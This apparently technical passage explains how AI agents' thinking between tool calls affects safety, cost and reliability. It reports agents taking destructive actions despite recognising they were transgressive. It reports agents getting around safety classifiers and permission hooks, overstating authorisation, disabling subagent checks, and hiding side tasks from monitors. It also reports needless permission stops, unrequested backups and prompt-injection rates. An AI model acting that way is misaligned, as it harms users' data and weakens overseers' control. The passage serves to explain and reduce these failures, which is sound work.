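A smaller piece of evidence avoids some of these problems by comparing steps within the same sessions. In a later reply, Cherny (posting as bcherny) said he had read five transcripts sent in by a user. He reported that Claude had produced no reasoning at the steps where it made up facts, such as a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages, and that the steps with deep reasoning were correct. The effort setting was high on every request, so adaptive thinking had skipped the reasoning on its own. This fits the idea that thinking helps an agent notice when it needs to look something up.

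Five transcripts from a complaint are still weak evidence. Cherny did not say how many steps without reasoning had turned out fine. Most steps in a run may not need reasoning, in which case skipping it would usually do no harm. To measure the risk, Anthropic would have to compare the error rate across all steps without reasoning with the rate for steps that had it. The steps would have to be matched by difficulty, since the model decides for itself when to think.

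### When the agent recognises the risk and acts anyway

Thinking can prevent a harmful action only if the agent would otherwise have missed or misjudged the danger. Some harmful actions have a different cause. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using methods that aim to identify what a model represents as it works. These analyses indicated that the model was "aware" the actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

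"Aware" here refers to information inside the model and doesn't have to imply anything about experience. If the analysis is right, the model already has the relevant fact when it acts, so pausing to find it would add nothing. A pause would help only if the model used it to weigh that fact more heavily against finishing the task.

If thinking between steps only helps an agent notice warnings it would otherwise overlook, it can't prevent the deletions an agent makes after seeing a warning. Suppose 60% of an agent's harmful deletions happen because it overlooked a warning in a tool result, and the other 40% happen because it saw the warning and went ahead. If thinking after each result catches half of the overlooked warnings, harmful deletions fall by 30%. Even if it caught all of them, 40% of the deletions would remain. The real shares are unknown and probably differ between models.

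Thinking might also make harm of this kind more likely, because getting around an obstacle takes planning. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks. A permission hook is a small program that the harness runs before a tool call to decide whether to allow it. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised, and in very rare cases it started subagents with their permission checks turned off. All of this occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. The model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursue a goal of its own.

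Thinking is always on for this model, so it could reason in words about the broken hook before it acted. An agent that couldn't do this might have retried the same call and then given up. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison showing whether thinking made the workarounds more or less common. In 2026, agents that could reason between steps also exceeded their authority in cybersecurity evaluations, and external evaluators caught those cases, which Anthropic's internal evaluations missed.

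Careful-sounding reasoning also doesn't prove careful conduct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its thinking and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Developers normally see only a summary of the thinking, which is even further removed from the process that produces the action. A harness can more reliably check the action itself. In Anthropic's products, a setting called auto mode combines the probes described above with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, whatever reasoning came before them.

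In a test of browser agents with 110 scenarios, auto mode reduced the rate of successful injections to zero, from 2.64% for Fable 5.1, 2.09% for Opus 5, and 0.28% for Sonnet 5. Thinking was on in both conditions, so these figures measure what the outside checks add to an agent that can already think. The attacks had worked on an older model, Opus 4.7, and new attacks might succeed more often.

Clear limits from the user may also help. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Such a model may obey a rule against touching the live database, yet break it if a message during the run claims that an administrator has approved the change. Before acting on that claim, the model needs to check who sent the message and whether that person had the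 authority to approve the change.

### When caution gets in the way

An agent can also be too cautious. Anthropic's table of prompting advice lists "caution that builds up" among the ways Claude Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models. The table also mentions approvals and finishing long tasks. At high effort and above, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply. It became the default Fable model in Claude Code on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog.

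The phrase suggests an agent that becomes more hesitant as a run goes on, possibly because its earlier reasoning stays in its input. If the agent writes at step 10 that a file might matter to someone else, it reads that doubt again at every later step, and each new thought can add another. After 100 steps, its input may contain dozens of its own warnings, most of them about risks that never materialised. The table doesn't establish this cause. A researcher could test it by taking a long run to the point where the agent begins to hesitate and continuing it several times, half of them with the earlier thoughts removed. If the agent hesitates less without those thoughts, they contributed to the caution.

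The behaviour could also have a simpler cause. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance at each step of stopping to ask a needless question. Over 10 steps, the chance of at least one stop is about 10%, but over 100 steps it is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Users would see the problem mainly in long runs even though the agent's caution never increased. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the rate of stops per step early and late in the same run.

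Anthropic had already described needless stops in its guide to an earlier model, Fable 5. Deep into a long session, the model occasionally pauses to ask permission when it already has what it needs to proceed. In very long sessions, it can also suggest starting a new session, offer to hand the work over, or cut its work short. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown or, if that isn't possible, telling the model that it has enough space left to continue.

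To reduce needless questions, Anthropic suggests telling the model to pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes to the scope of the task, and information that only the user can provide. If nobody is watching the run, a system reminder can add that questions will block the work and that the agent should go ahead, without asking, with reversible actions that follow from the original request. If the model has already stopped without good reason, a reply such as "continue" is usually enough, but an agent working overnight may wait eight hours for that reply.

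This advice depends on the agent recognising which actions are reversible. If it mistakes an irreversible database change for a reversible one, an instruction meant to prevent needless questions about things like renaming a file could also stop it from asking before making that change. A developer can reduce this risk by listing the irreversible tools by name, so that the agent doesn't have to identify them itself at each step.

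Cautious actions can go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 occasionally makes unrequested backups of a project's code. An extra backup is usually harmless, but it may contain confidential files or confuse colleagues who find it later. Anthropic's remedy is to tell the model what it should and shouldn't do. For example, when a user is only describing a problem, the model should report what it finds and wait for a request before changing anything.

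Agents can also ask needless questions when they think only briefly. In benvanik's analysis, a program that watched for unwanted phrases caught the agent 173 times between 8 and 25 March, when the estimated length of thinking was low. In 40 of these cases, the agent was asking for permission with phrases such as "should I continue?", and in 18 it had proposed to stop early. The report's count of zero before 8 March is a poor baseline, because the user wrote the program in response to these behaviours. Even so, a developer who sees needless questions can't assume that less thinking would stop them.

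Prompts can change how readily an agent acts, even when its thinking settings stay the same. Anthropic publishes one sample instruction that tells Claude to make changes by default and another that tells it to make none until the user clearly asks. An experiment on thinking and caution therefore has to give every group the same instructions about when to act, or it will mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of thinking.

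## How can a developer get thinking at the steps that matter?

A developer can make Claude more likely to think before a risky call, but as of November 2026 no setting guarantees a thinking block at a particular step. The controls differ mainly in scope. Some apply to a whole run, while others can apply to just one response, such as the one in which an agent decides whether to delete a folder.

### What adaptive thinking changed

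Older Claude models use a fixed thinking budget. The developer turns thinking on and sets a maximum number of tokens, and each turn then starts with a thinking block. In this mode, the API requires the latest turn in the history to start with one.

Anthropic says that with adaptive thinking, how much Claude thinks depends on the effort level and the complexity of the request. A turn no longer has to start with a thinking block, so a missing block doesn't mean anything has gone wrong.

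However, a step's complexity is a poor guide to its risk. Claude may skip thinking after a folder listing because the listing is short and easy to read, even if the next call deletes the folder. It may also think at length about a hard puzzle when a wrong answer would do no harm. The developer therefore has to tell the model which steps are risky, or raise the effort at those steps.

| Control | What it covers | Can it target one step? |
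|---|---|---|
| Effort level | Whole requests, usually the whole run | Only if the harness changes it between requests |
| System prompt | Every request | Only by describing the step in words |
| Phrase in the newest message | The next response | Yes |
| Per-message effort | Every response from that point on | Yes, if the harness resets it afterwards |
| Reminder after tool results | The next response | Yes |
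| "Think" tool | One extra request | Yes, if the model calls it or the harness can force it |

### Controls that cover the whole run

The effort level is the main control. In the table below, the thinking column gives Anthropic's description from September 2026, and the last column gives its suggested uses from November.

| Effort | Thinking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| `max` | Always, with no limit on depth | The deepest reasoning |
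| `xhigh` | Always, and at length | Coding and agent tasks of more than 30 minutes |
| `high` | Almost always | Complex reasoning, hard coding, agent tasks |
| `medium` | Moderate; may skip simple requests | Agent tasks that balance speed, cost and quality |
| `low` | Minimal; skips simple tasks | Quick, cheap work, such as subagents |

The thinking column overstates how much agents think. Anthropic's *Effort* (November 2026) also warns that requests that only process tool results can skip thinking at any effort level.

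At lower effort levels, Claude also tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one, and act without explaining its plan first. Low effort can therefore reduce thinking both directly and by giving the model fewer results to think about. Anthropic warns that low effort makes Claude Haiku 5.5 more likely to skip a check in long agent prompts.

Higher effort can make an agent more careful in some ways and less careful in others. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking in with the user. At low effort, Claude tends to ask for context rather than use tokens to work something out. A developer who raises the effort so that an agent examines folders more closely may find that it also asks fewer questions before deleting them.

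Switching models can change how much an agent thinks, even if the code stays the same. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. An agent that moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort level drops from high to medium. The same level also means different amounts of thinking on different models, so Anthropic recommends testing the levels again after a switch.

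The system prompt also applies to every request, but it can single out particular actions. Anthropic recommends setting the effort level first and adding prompt guidance only if Claude still thinks too much or too little. The guidance can be a single sentence telling Claude that the task needs careful, multi-step reasoning. Small changes in wording can matter, so if one phrasing doesn't work, Anthropic suggests trying a more direct one.

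Prompts can't always control how much a model thinks. In Anthropic's testing, at medium effort and above, Claude Fable 5.2 kept thinking even when told to answer directly without deliberating. When Opus 4.7 reasons too shallowly, Anthropic recommends raising the effort level instead of changing the prompt.

Developers should also look for older instructions that discourage thinking. Anthropic's sample prompt for reducing thinking tells Claude to respond directly when in doubt. That can save time in a chatbot, but an agent that can delete files needs an exception telling it to think when it is unsure about a deletion.

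### Controls that cover a single step

The simplest way to target one step is to add a sentence to the newest message. During a run, that message usually contains tool results, and the harness can add the sentence after them. Anthropic suggests "Please think hard before responding" to encourage thinking on planning steps and "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it on routine confirmations. The harness has to check that a confirmation is routine before suppressing thinking, because the last request before a deletion can look routine too.

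On some models, the harness can instead change the effort level partway through a run. It adds a system message that has no text but sets a new effort level for the responses that follow. Anthropic lists this feature for Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The feature is in beta, and according to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a request fails with an error if the model doesn't support it or the beta header is missing. Changing the ordinary effort setting between requests also works, but it can make the run more expensive, as a later section explains.

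The harness has to raise the effort before the model writes its next response, so it can't first check whether that response contains a deletion. The preview and commit tools described earlier help because the agent decides whether to delete the folder right after `preview_delete` returns a result. The harness can raise the effort from medium to `xhigh` for that response and set it back to medium after the next tool result. Claude may still skip the thinking, but it is less likely to.

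The harness can also add a reminder after the preview result, such as "Check the owner, the last change and the backup before you decide." In the Claude API, the reminder can be one of the expiring system messages described earlier. Pydantic's Python library for building agents sends reminders this way automatically on Claude models that support it.

The reminder has to come after the tool results, because Anthropic's API returns an error if a system message with text stands between a tool call and its result. Anthropic trained Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions planted in tool results, and *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* warns that these models may mistake a system message right after the results for a planted instruction and ignore it. For messages from the user, Anthropic's solution is to put them in the same message as the tool results, but it still recommends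 system messages for reminders. A developer should therefore test whether reminders have any effect on these two models.

A "think" tool is another way to get a written thought at a chosen step. Anthropic no longer recommends the tool for most uses, but it may have one advantage over thinking blocks on models that accept forced tool use, such as Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, because the harness can require a call to it after each preview. The response then contains no thinking block, but the model has to write its thought as the tool's input, where the developer can read it.

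This method needs an extra request for each thought, and the model may fill in the field without thinking much. It doesn't work on the newer models that reject forced tool use. On several new models, Anthropic may also refuse requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its reply. It is unclear whether this affects a think tool, so a developer should test the tool on the chosen model first.

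### Settings that can turn thinking off by accident

Claude has to use one thinking mode for a whole turn, including all its tool calls, so a developer can't save money by turning thinking off while an agent lists folders and turning it on just before a deletion. Anthropic says that if the harness switches modes partway through a turn, the API silently disables thinking for that request. The agent then carries out the deletion without thinking, even though the developer's code turned thinking on.

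If a developer switches thinking off during a turn, the agent also loses its earlier reasoning from that turn, because the API removes the existing thinking blocks from the model's input for that request.

This can happen by accident on Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and on Sonnet 4.6, where thinking is off unless the request turns it on. Suppose a harness includes the thinking setting in its main loop but leaves it out of the code that retries failed requests. A network error mid-run would then switch thinking off. This mistake can't happen on Opus 5.5 or the Fable and Mythos models, where thinking is always on.

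The safer approach is to leave thinking on from the start of the turn at a low or medium effort level and raise the effort at the risky step. On models that don't support setting effort per message, the harness can split the task into two turns, as described earlier, and change the thinking setting between them.

The name of Sonnet 5.5's `between_tools` setting can also mislead developers, because the setting turns off up-front thinking but doesn't guarantee that the model reasons about tool results.

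The `between_tools` setting works only at high effort or below, and the harness can't change the effort during a conversation that uses it. So a developer who wants to raise the effort before a deletion has to use adaptive thinking instead.

Turning thinking off can cause other mistakes. Opus 5 can occasionally write a tool call as plain text, which the harness won't run. Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also asked for output in JSON, a structured data format. In the storage task, the skipped call could be the check for a backup.

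### A sample instruction

An instruction for a storage agent could name the risky tools and list the facts that the agent needs before it uses them. The following example could go in the system prompt:

> Before you call `commit_delete` or `change_permissions`, think about the tool results you have received and confirm that:
>
> - The folder is in the area that the user asked you to clear.
> - Every file in the folder belongs to the user's team.
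> - Nobody has changed a file in the past 90 days, and no file indicates that someone needs to keep the folder.
> - A backup exists on a different storage volume.
>
> Base each point on a tool result from this run, not on an assumption. If a result is missing, make a read-only call to get it. If you can't confirm a point, leave the folder unchanged, list it in your final report, and continue with the other folders.
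>
> You don't need this check to list folders, read files or run previews.

The instruction names the tools, so the agent doesn't have to work out which actions are irreversible. It requires evidence from the run because an agent can think at length and still rely on a wrong guess. In the PocketOS case, the agent would have needed a lookup to answer the question about the backup, because the backups were on the volume it deleted.

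The agent leaves doubtful folders alone and continues, so an unattended run doesn't stop at the first question. The last line is meant to prevent needless checks on harmless steps. The instruction also calls for thinking, not for written-out reasoning, which some models may refuse to provide.

Anthropic publishes a more general prompt that instructs Claude to reflect on the quality of tool results, plan the next steps and then take the best action. This suits a research agent, which may need to reconsider its plan after any search. For a storage agent, the prompt applies to hundreds of harmless listings as well as the deletions, and it doesn't specify what the agent has to find out before deleting anything.

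Anthropic's prompt on reversible actions, described earlier, is closer to the sample. It tells Claude to confirm risky actions with the user and, unlike the sample, covers actions the developer didn't think to list. But the agent has to recognise that an action is irreversible, and asking the user is little help when the user is away.

The reversible-actions prompt also tells Claude not to use destructive actions as a shortcut around obstacles. That line would be useful in the sample, because the PocketOS agent deleted the volume while trying to get past a credential error. Anthropic's guidance for Fable 5.1 adds that evidence must support the specific action, and the sample turns this requirement into facts that a developer can check.

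Anthropic also gives reasons to keep such instructions short. It says that a general prompt to think thoroughly often produces better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. To avoid this problem, the sample lists what must be true and leaves the reasoning to the model. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5 already checks its work well, and that verification instructions written for earlier models can make it check too much. A developer using Opus 5 should test whether the sample prevents any mistakes before keeping it.

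A plainly worded instruction is usually enough. Anthropic says that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models did, and that phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST" can make them use tools too often.

### Checking whether the instruction works

Anthropic recommends running a representative sample of requests with and without new guidance and comparing how often Claude thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good the answers are. For an agent, the overall rate of thinking can rise even if the agent thinks no more often at the steps that matter. Suppose a run has 40 responses, and in two of them the agent decides whether to delete a folder. Without the guidance, it thinks in one of those two responses and in 20 of the other 38. With the guidance, it still thinks in one of the two, but in 30 of the other 38. The overall rate rises from 53% to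 78%.

A developer can measure the decisions directly:

1. Prepare a disposable copy of the storage system with both dangerous and harmless folders.
2. Run the same tasks with and without the instruction, at the same effort level and with one tool call per response.
3. Find every response that comes right after a preview result, whether or not the agent then deletes the folder.
4. For each one, record whether it contains a thinking block, how many thinking tokens it used, and what the agent did.

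Counting only the responses that contain a deletion would leave out the cases in which thinking helped. If the agent thinks about a preview and decides to leave the folder alone, there is no deletion to count.

Anthropic's API reports the number of thinking tokens in each response under `usage.output_tokens_details.thinking_tokens`. This number counts the original reasoning, not the summary, so developers can use it even when the reasoning is hidden. If the harness streams its responses, the number arrives only in the final usage update.

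Progress updates complicate the count because they also arrive as thinking blocks, although the `updates` display setting makes most of them recognisable. Anthropic counts these updates as output tokens but doesn't specify whether the thinking-token figure includes them. A few thinking tokens next to an update are therefore weak evidence that the agent reasoned about the folder.

Suppose each run has one decision, and the agent thinks at 42 of 100 decisions without the instruction and at 75 of 100 with it. The difference is 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 46 points. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, about 31 runs per group would usually be enough to detect an effect this large, far fewer than a test of harmful actions needs.

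The smaller experiment measures only whether the agent thinks more often. The developer also has to compare how many dangerous folders the agent deletes and how many harmless ones it skips, since extra thinking may change neither. Even with the instruction, the agent in this example decides without thinking in a quarter of cases, so the developer has reason to keep a check outside the model, such as a `commit_delete` tool that blocks the deletion when there is no backup.

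### What hidden thinking keeps from the developer

Token counts can show that the agent thought before a decision, but not what it thought about. An agent might use 800 thinking tokens after a preview to plan its final report and never consider who owns the folder. The developer can't read the original reasoning to find out.

A developer can request summaries of the agent's thinking in the test runs. If the summaries often mention the owner and the backup when the agent has the instruction, and rarely when it doesn't, that suggests the instruction works. But a different model writes the summaries and may leave out a point the agent considered, so a summary that doesn't mention the backup doesn't prove that the agent forgot about it.

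The developer can check the agent's actions more reliably than its reasoning. In the run's log, the developer can see whether the agent looked up the backup before deleting the folder. The `commit_delete` tool can also require the agent to fill in the folder's owner, the date of the last change and the location of the backup. The harness can compare these values with its own records and refuse the deletion if they don't match. This catches a wrong fact before the deletion, but doesn't reveal why the agent chose to delete the folder.

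### The equivalents for OpenAI's models

OpenAI's models also have an effort setting, which the harness sends with each request. Because each step in a run is usually a separate request, the harness can raise the effort after a preview result and then lower it again. NanoGPT, which resells access to several companies' models, also documents effort changes inside a conversation with GPT-6 Astra, from `low` to `xhigh`. This account is second-hand, so developers should test the feature on OpenAI's own API before relying on it.

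Prompts matter on OpenAI's models too. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* reports, from internal tests and customer feedback, that small changes to prompt structure and reasoning settings often bring large gains in correctness and speed. The guide covers an older model, and the claim is about general performance rather than thinking after tool results. The sample instruction can go in a developer message, OpenAI's counterpart to the system prompt.

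The same test works with OpenAI's models, because the API reports the reasoning tokens for each response. Counting is a little easier than with Claude, because OpenAI's models write their progress notes as ordinary messages, separate from the reasoning items, so a note about the next step doesn't look like reasoning. The developer still can't read the original reasoning and has to judge the agent by its calls and the evidence it supplies.

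## How much of the context does the reasoning take up, and what is lost by clearing it?

By the fiftieth step of a run, an agent's old reasoning can fill about a quarter of its input, and tool results can fill more than half. Harnesses often clear one or the other to make room. Clearing old reasoning has lowered benchmark scores by many points for some agents and not at all for others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the agent's conclusions also exist somewhere else, such as in a file.

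### How the history grows

Every request repeats everything before it. Let S be the size of the starting prompt, which includes the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's task. If each step adds t tokens of thinking, c tokens of tool call and r tokens of tool result, the size of request n is

S + (n − 1)(t + c + r)

In a run of 50 steps with S = 20,000, t = 800, c = 200 and r = 2,000 (illustrative round figures, not measurements), the input grows by 3,000 tokens per step. The last request therefore contains 20,000 + 49 × 3,000 = 167,000 tokens.

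| Part of request 50 | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 20,000 | 12% |
| Old thinking | 39,200 | 23% |
| Tool calls | 9,800 | 6% |
| Tool results | 98,000 | 59% |

The model writes 40,000 tokens of thinking during the run but receives far more than that as input. The thinking from step 1 comes back in 49 later requests, the thinking from step 2 in 48, and so on:

800 × (49 + 48 + … + 1) = 800 × 1,225 = 980,000 tokens

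In a 50-step run, the model receives each thinking token as input 24.5 times on average. In a 100-step run, it writes twice as much thinking but receives about four times as much of it as input, 3.96 million tokens. Prompt caching makes most of this repeated input cheap, as the next section explains, but the old thinking still takes up space in every request.

The share depends heavily on t. At 4,000 thinking tokens per step, which a hard task at high effort could require, the last request would carry about 324,000 tokens, and 61% of them would be old thinking. With the original figures, a model with a one-million-token window could continue for about 325 steps, or about 445 if its input contained no old thinking.

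Models that keep only the current turn's reasoning save space only when the user writes often. Suppose the same 50 steps are spread over five turns of ten steps each, with short user messages in between. In the last request, a model that keeps everything has 39,200 tokens of old thinking, while one that keeps only the current turn's reasoning has 7,200. Over the whole run, the second model receives 180,000 tokens of repeated thinking instead of 980,000. A long unattended run is a single turn, so this saving disappears.

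### Ways to reclaim space

The Claude API can clear old thinking through a setting called `clear_thinking_20251015`. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, as of October 2026, its `keep` value is either "all" or the number of recent turns whose thinking should stay. In the example with five turns, keeping two would remove 24,000 tokens from the last request. The API clears the thinking on its server just before the prompt reaches the model, while the harness keeps sending the full history. The response includes the number of turns and tokens cleared. On models with a prefix check, clearing on the server doesn't invalidate the remaining thinking blocks.

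The setting counts turns, and a long unattended run is a single turn, so even the strictest value, one turn, keeps all of the run's reasoning. A designer who needs space partway through has to remove something else.

**Clearing old tool results.** A second setting replaces the oldest tool results with a short placeholder. By default it starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. In the example run, this happens at request 28, which would carry 101,000 tokens. The API removes 24 results, leaving about 53,000 tokens. Clearing all the old thinking at that point would have freed only 21,600 tokens.

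It's usually better to clear tool results before reasoning, because the agent can often fetch a result again, for example by reopening a file, but can't look up why it made an earlier decision. Anthropic describes the method as clearing results that the agent can fetch again while keeping the record that the call happened. Some results can't be fetched twice, such as a one-time code or the state of a system before a change. The `exclude_tools` option prevents the results of named tools from being cleared.

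Anthropic reported in September 2025 that context editing improved performance by 29% on an internal test of agents that search for information, and by 39% when combined with a memory tool for saving notes outside the conversation. In a 100-turn web-search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks where they would otherwise have run out of context. Anthropic published no baseline scores, and these figures don't show what clearing thinking alone would do.

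**Compaction.** The harness can also ask a model to summarise the history, then continue from the summary. In Anthropic's software development kit, this happens by default once a request and its response exceed 100,000 tokens, and the messages shrink to about 2,000 or 3,000 tokens. This removes all the thinking blocks, including those of the current turn, so their content survives only where the summary repeats it. By default, Anthropic instructs the model to include decisions and their reasons, approaches that failed, constraints from the user, and promises made to the user.

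If compaction starts while a tool call is waiting for its result, the kit deletes the call, and Claude has to make it again if it still needs the result. Anthropic considers compaction a poor fit for tasks that need precise recall of early details or exact values for many variables. OpenAI has also built compaction into its models, and says it trained GPT-5.6 to work with both reasoning kept across turns and the API's own compaction.

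### A clearing that didn't stop

For about two weeks in spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code cleared much of the agent's old reasoning in some sessions. Anthropic's April review, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced a month of complaints to three changes.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old thinking once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, and then go back to sending the full reasoning history. The prompt cache no longer covered such a session, so the next request would be slow and expensive anyway. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case from Boris Cherny, in which a user returning to a session of 900,000 tokens could use up a large part of a usage limit with one message.

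Claude Code used `clear_thinking_20251015` with `keep` set to one, but a bug made it keep sending this setting with every request until the session's process ended. Each new message from the user therefore removed more of Claude's past reasoning. If the user wrote while Claude was in the middle of using tools, the message started a new turn, and Claude lost the reasoning for the work it was doing. It continued the task with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

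Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because removing thinking on each request meant that requests no longer matched the cache.

The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April in version 2.1.101. Afterwards it ran its own review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the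 relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The tests treated an hour's pause as a rare case, but it is not rare for every user. Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time writing in such sessions than in new ones.

The incident is the clearest public example of what happens when an agent loses its earlier reasoning, but it doesn't show how much damage the loss did. Two other changes overlapped with it, and Anthropic has published no score for the clearing bug alone. The lower default effort that Cherny described was in place from early March to 7 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write less, which lowered results on one evaluation by about 3%, and removed it four days later. The bug affected Claude Code and two related products on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but not the API.

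### Experiments that delete earlier reasoning

Several model developers have published comparisons of the same model with and without its earlier reasoning. MiniMax (2025) did so for M2 because many developers' programs were dropping the reasoning by mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends the API that carries reasoning from one request to the next, and The Decoder reports the guide's figures for GPT-5.

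| Model | Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | τ² (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| MiniMax M2 | BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | GAIA (research with tools) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| MiniMax M2 | xBench (agent tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | τ-bench, retail tasks | 78.2 | 73.9 |

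On τ-bench, the gain for GPT-5 is about five of the 115 retail tasks. OpenAI earlier reported an improvement of about 3% for o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench, close to MiniMax's small gain on the same kind of task. Gains may be smaller on coding tasks because a coding agent's conclusions end up in the code it writes, while an agent that searches the web or talks to a customer records less outside its reasoning.

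All of these numbers come from companies that were encouraging developers to send the reasoning back, and MiniMax doesn't report how many runs it made. MiniMax designed M2 to carry its reasoning forward, so a history without it may be unlike what the model was trained on. That would lower the score even if the missing text contained nothing useful.

Tests on small open models mostly agree with the vendors. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3 models by about 2–5% on conversations with several rounds of tool calls. When He and colleagues compared two versions of DeepTool, the one that kept its thinking did better on all seven benchmarks.

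Other experiments found that agents could lose much of their past reasoning without scoring lower. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 office, coding, security and web tasks. After each step, a smaller model estimated how predictable each paragraph of the agent's latest reasoning was, and the harness deleted the most predictable 80%. The average score rose from 69.9 to 71.8, and total token use fell by 18.5%.

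That average combines very different results for different kinds of task. Security scores rose by 22.9 points, while coding fell by 6.4, office work by 4.2 and web tasks by 2.2. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the security score, by 20 points. The security gain therefore probably has little to do with which reasoning the harness deleted. Without that gain, the method would have lowered the average.

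Deleting all the old reasoning on those 80 tasks reduced token use by 63%, far more than the growth formula predicts. The formula assumes that the agent takes the same steps either way, but removing reasoning changes the agent's next call and therefore the number of steps that follow. Wang and colleagues found that deleting 10% of the reasoning saved more input tokens than deleting 20%. A designer who clears thinking to save tokens has to measure token use over whole runs, because the agent may finish sooner or may use the saved tokens to work things out again.

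In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues stopped runs at a fixed point, removed different parts of the reasoning and scored what the agent did next against a set of rules. The score was 0.872 with either the full history or only the latest reasoning, 0.760 without the latest reasoning, and 0.675 without any reasoning. But once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing the reasoning that followed left the score unchanged at 0.759. They conclude that old reasoning matters most when it is the only record of a plan or conclusion.

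*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a summary is made without the model's earlier reasoning. When a run reached 160,000 tokens, the harness removed the thinking blocks and then had the model summarise the rest. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 with this method and 0.59 with an ordinary summary, while the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex didn't fall. Each score rests on three papers with two runs each, so the difference between the models could partly be luck. Even so, a designer can't assume that a clearing method that worked for one model is safe for another.

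The two models with context windows of about a million tokens scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues point out that benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is, because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its work from disk.

### Thinking again or remembering

An agent with interleaved thinking may not need its old reasoning if it can work out the answer again. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) used a small file system to separate recomputing an answer from remembering it. The agent had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. From time to time, a background job switched the lock on one file and announced which file it was, but not whether it was now locked. The full record of events and commands stayed in the prompt, so the agent could work out which files were locked.

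When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the reasoning it did just before each command.

Keeping the reasoning helped more in longer episodes. With 16 steps instead of eight, the rate was 4.6% when the agent lost its earlier reasoning and 1.7% when it kept it. Earlier reasoning also helped at steps where the agent didn't think. In saved decisions from Qwen3-8B, it reduced violations from about 5 to about 1 per 100. This matters for adaptive thinking, which can skip reasoning at such steps. The test used small open models on an invented task and kept the full event record, which a real harness often clears along with the reasoning.

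### When old reasoning misleads

A retained thought can mislead an agent because it reflects what the agent knew when it wrote it. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at 75 cases in which an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked and an announcement then revealed that the file's lock had switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B wrongly moved the newly locked file in 10 cases when the prompt contained only its past commands, and in 31 when it also contained its past notes.

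Fresh reasoning helped only partly, since the agent still moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases with its notes in view. In each of those 21, the file's lock had also switched earlier in the run, and the agent may have confused the two events. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements cut unsafe moves from 26 to 13. A harness could do the same with little effort by putting a time or step number on each tool result.

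Old reasoning can also lower performance when no fact has changed. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of conversation. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning lowered the average result in three of them, including one where it tries to persuade someone to donate money, and raised it slightly in bargaining. These conversations involved no tool calls, so the effect may differ for an agent working on files.

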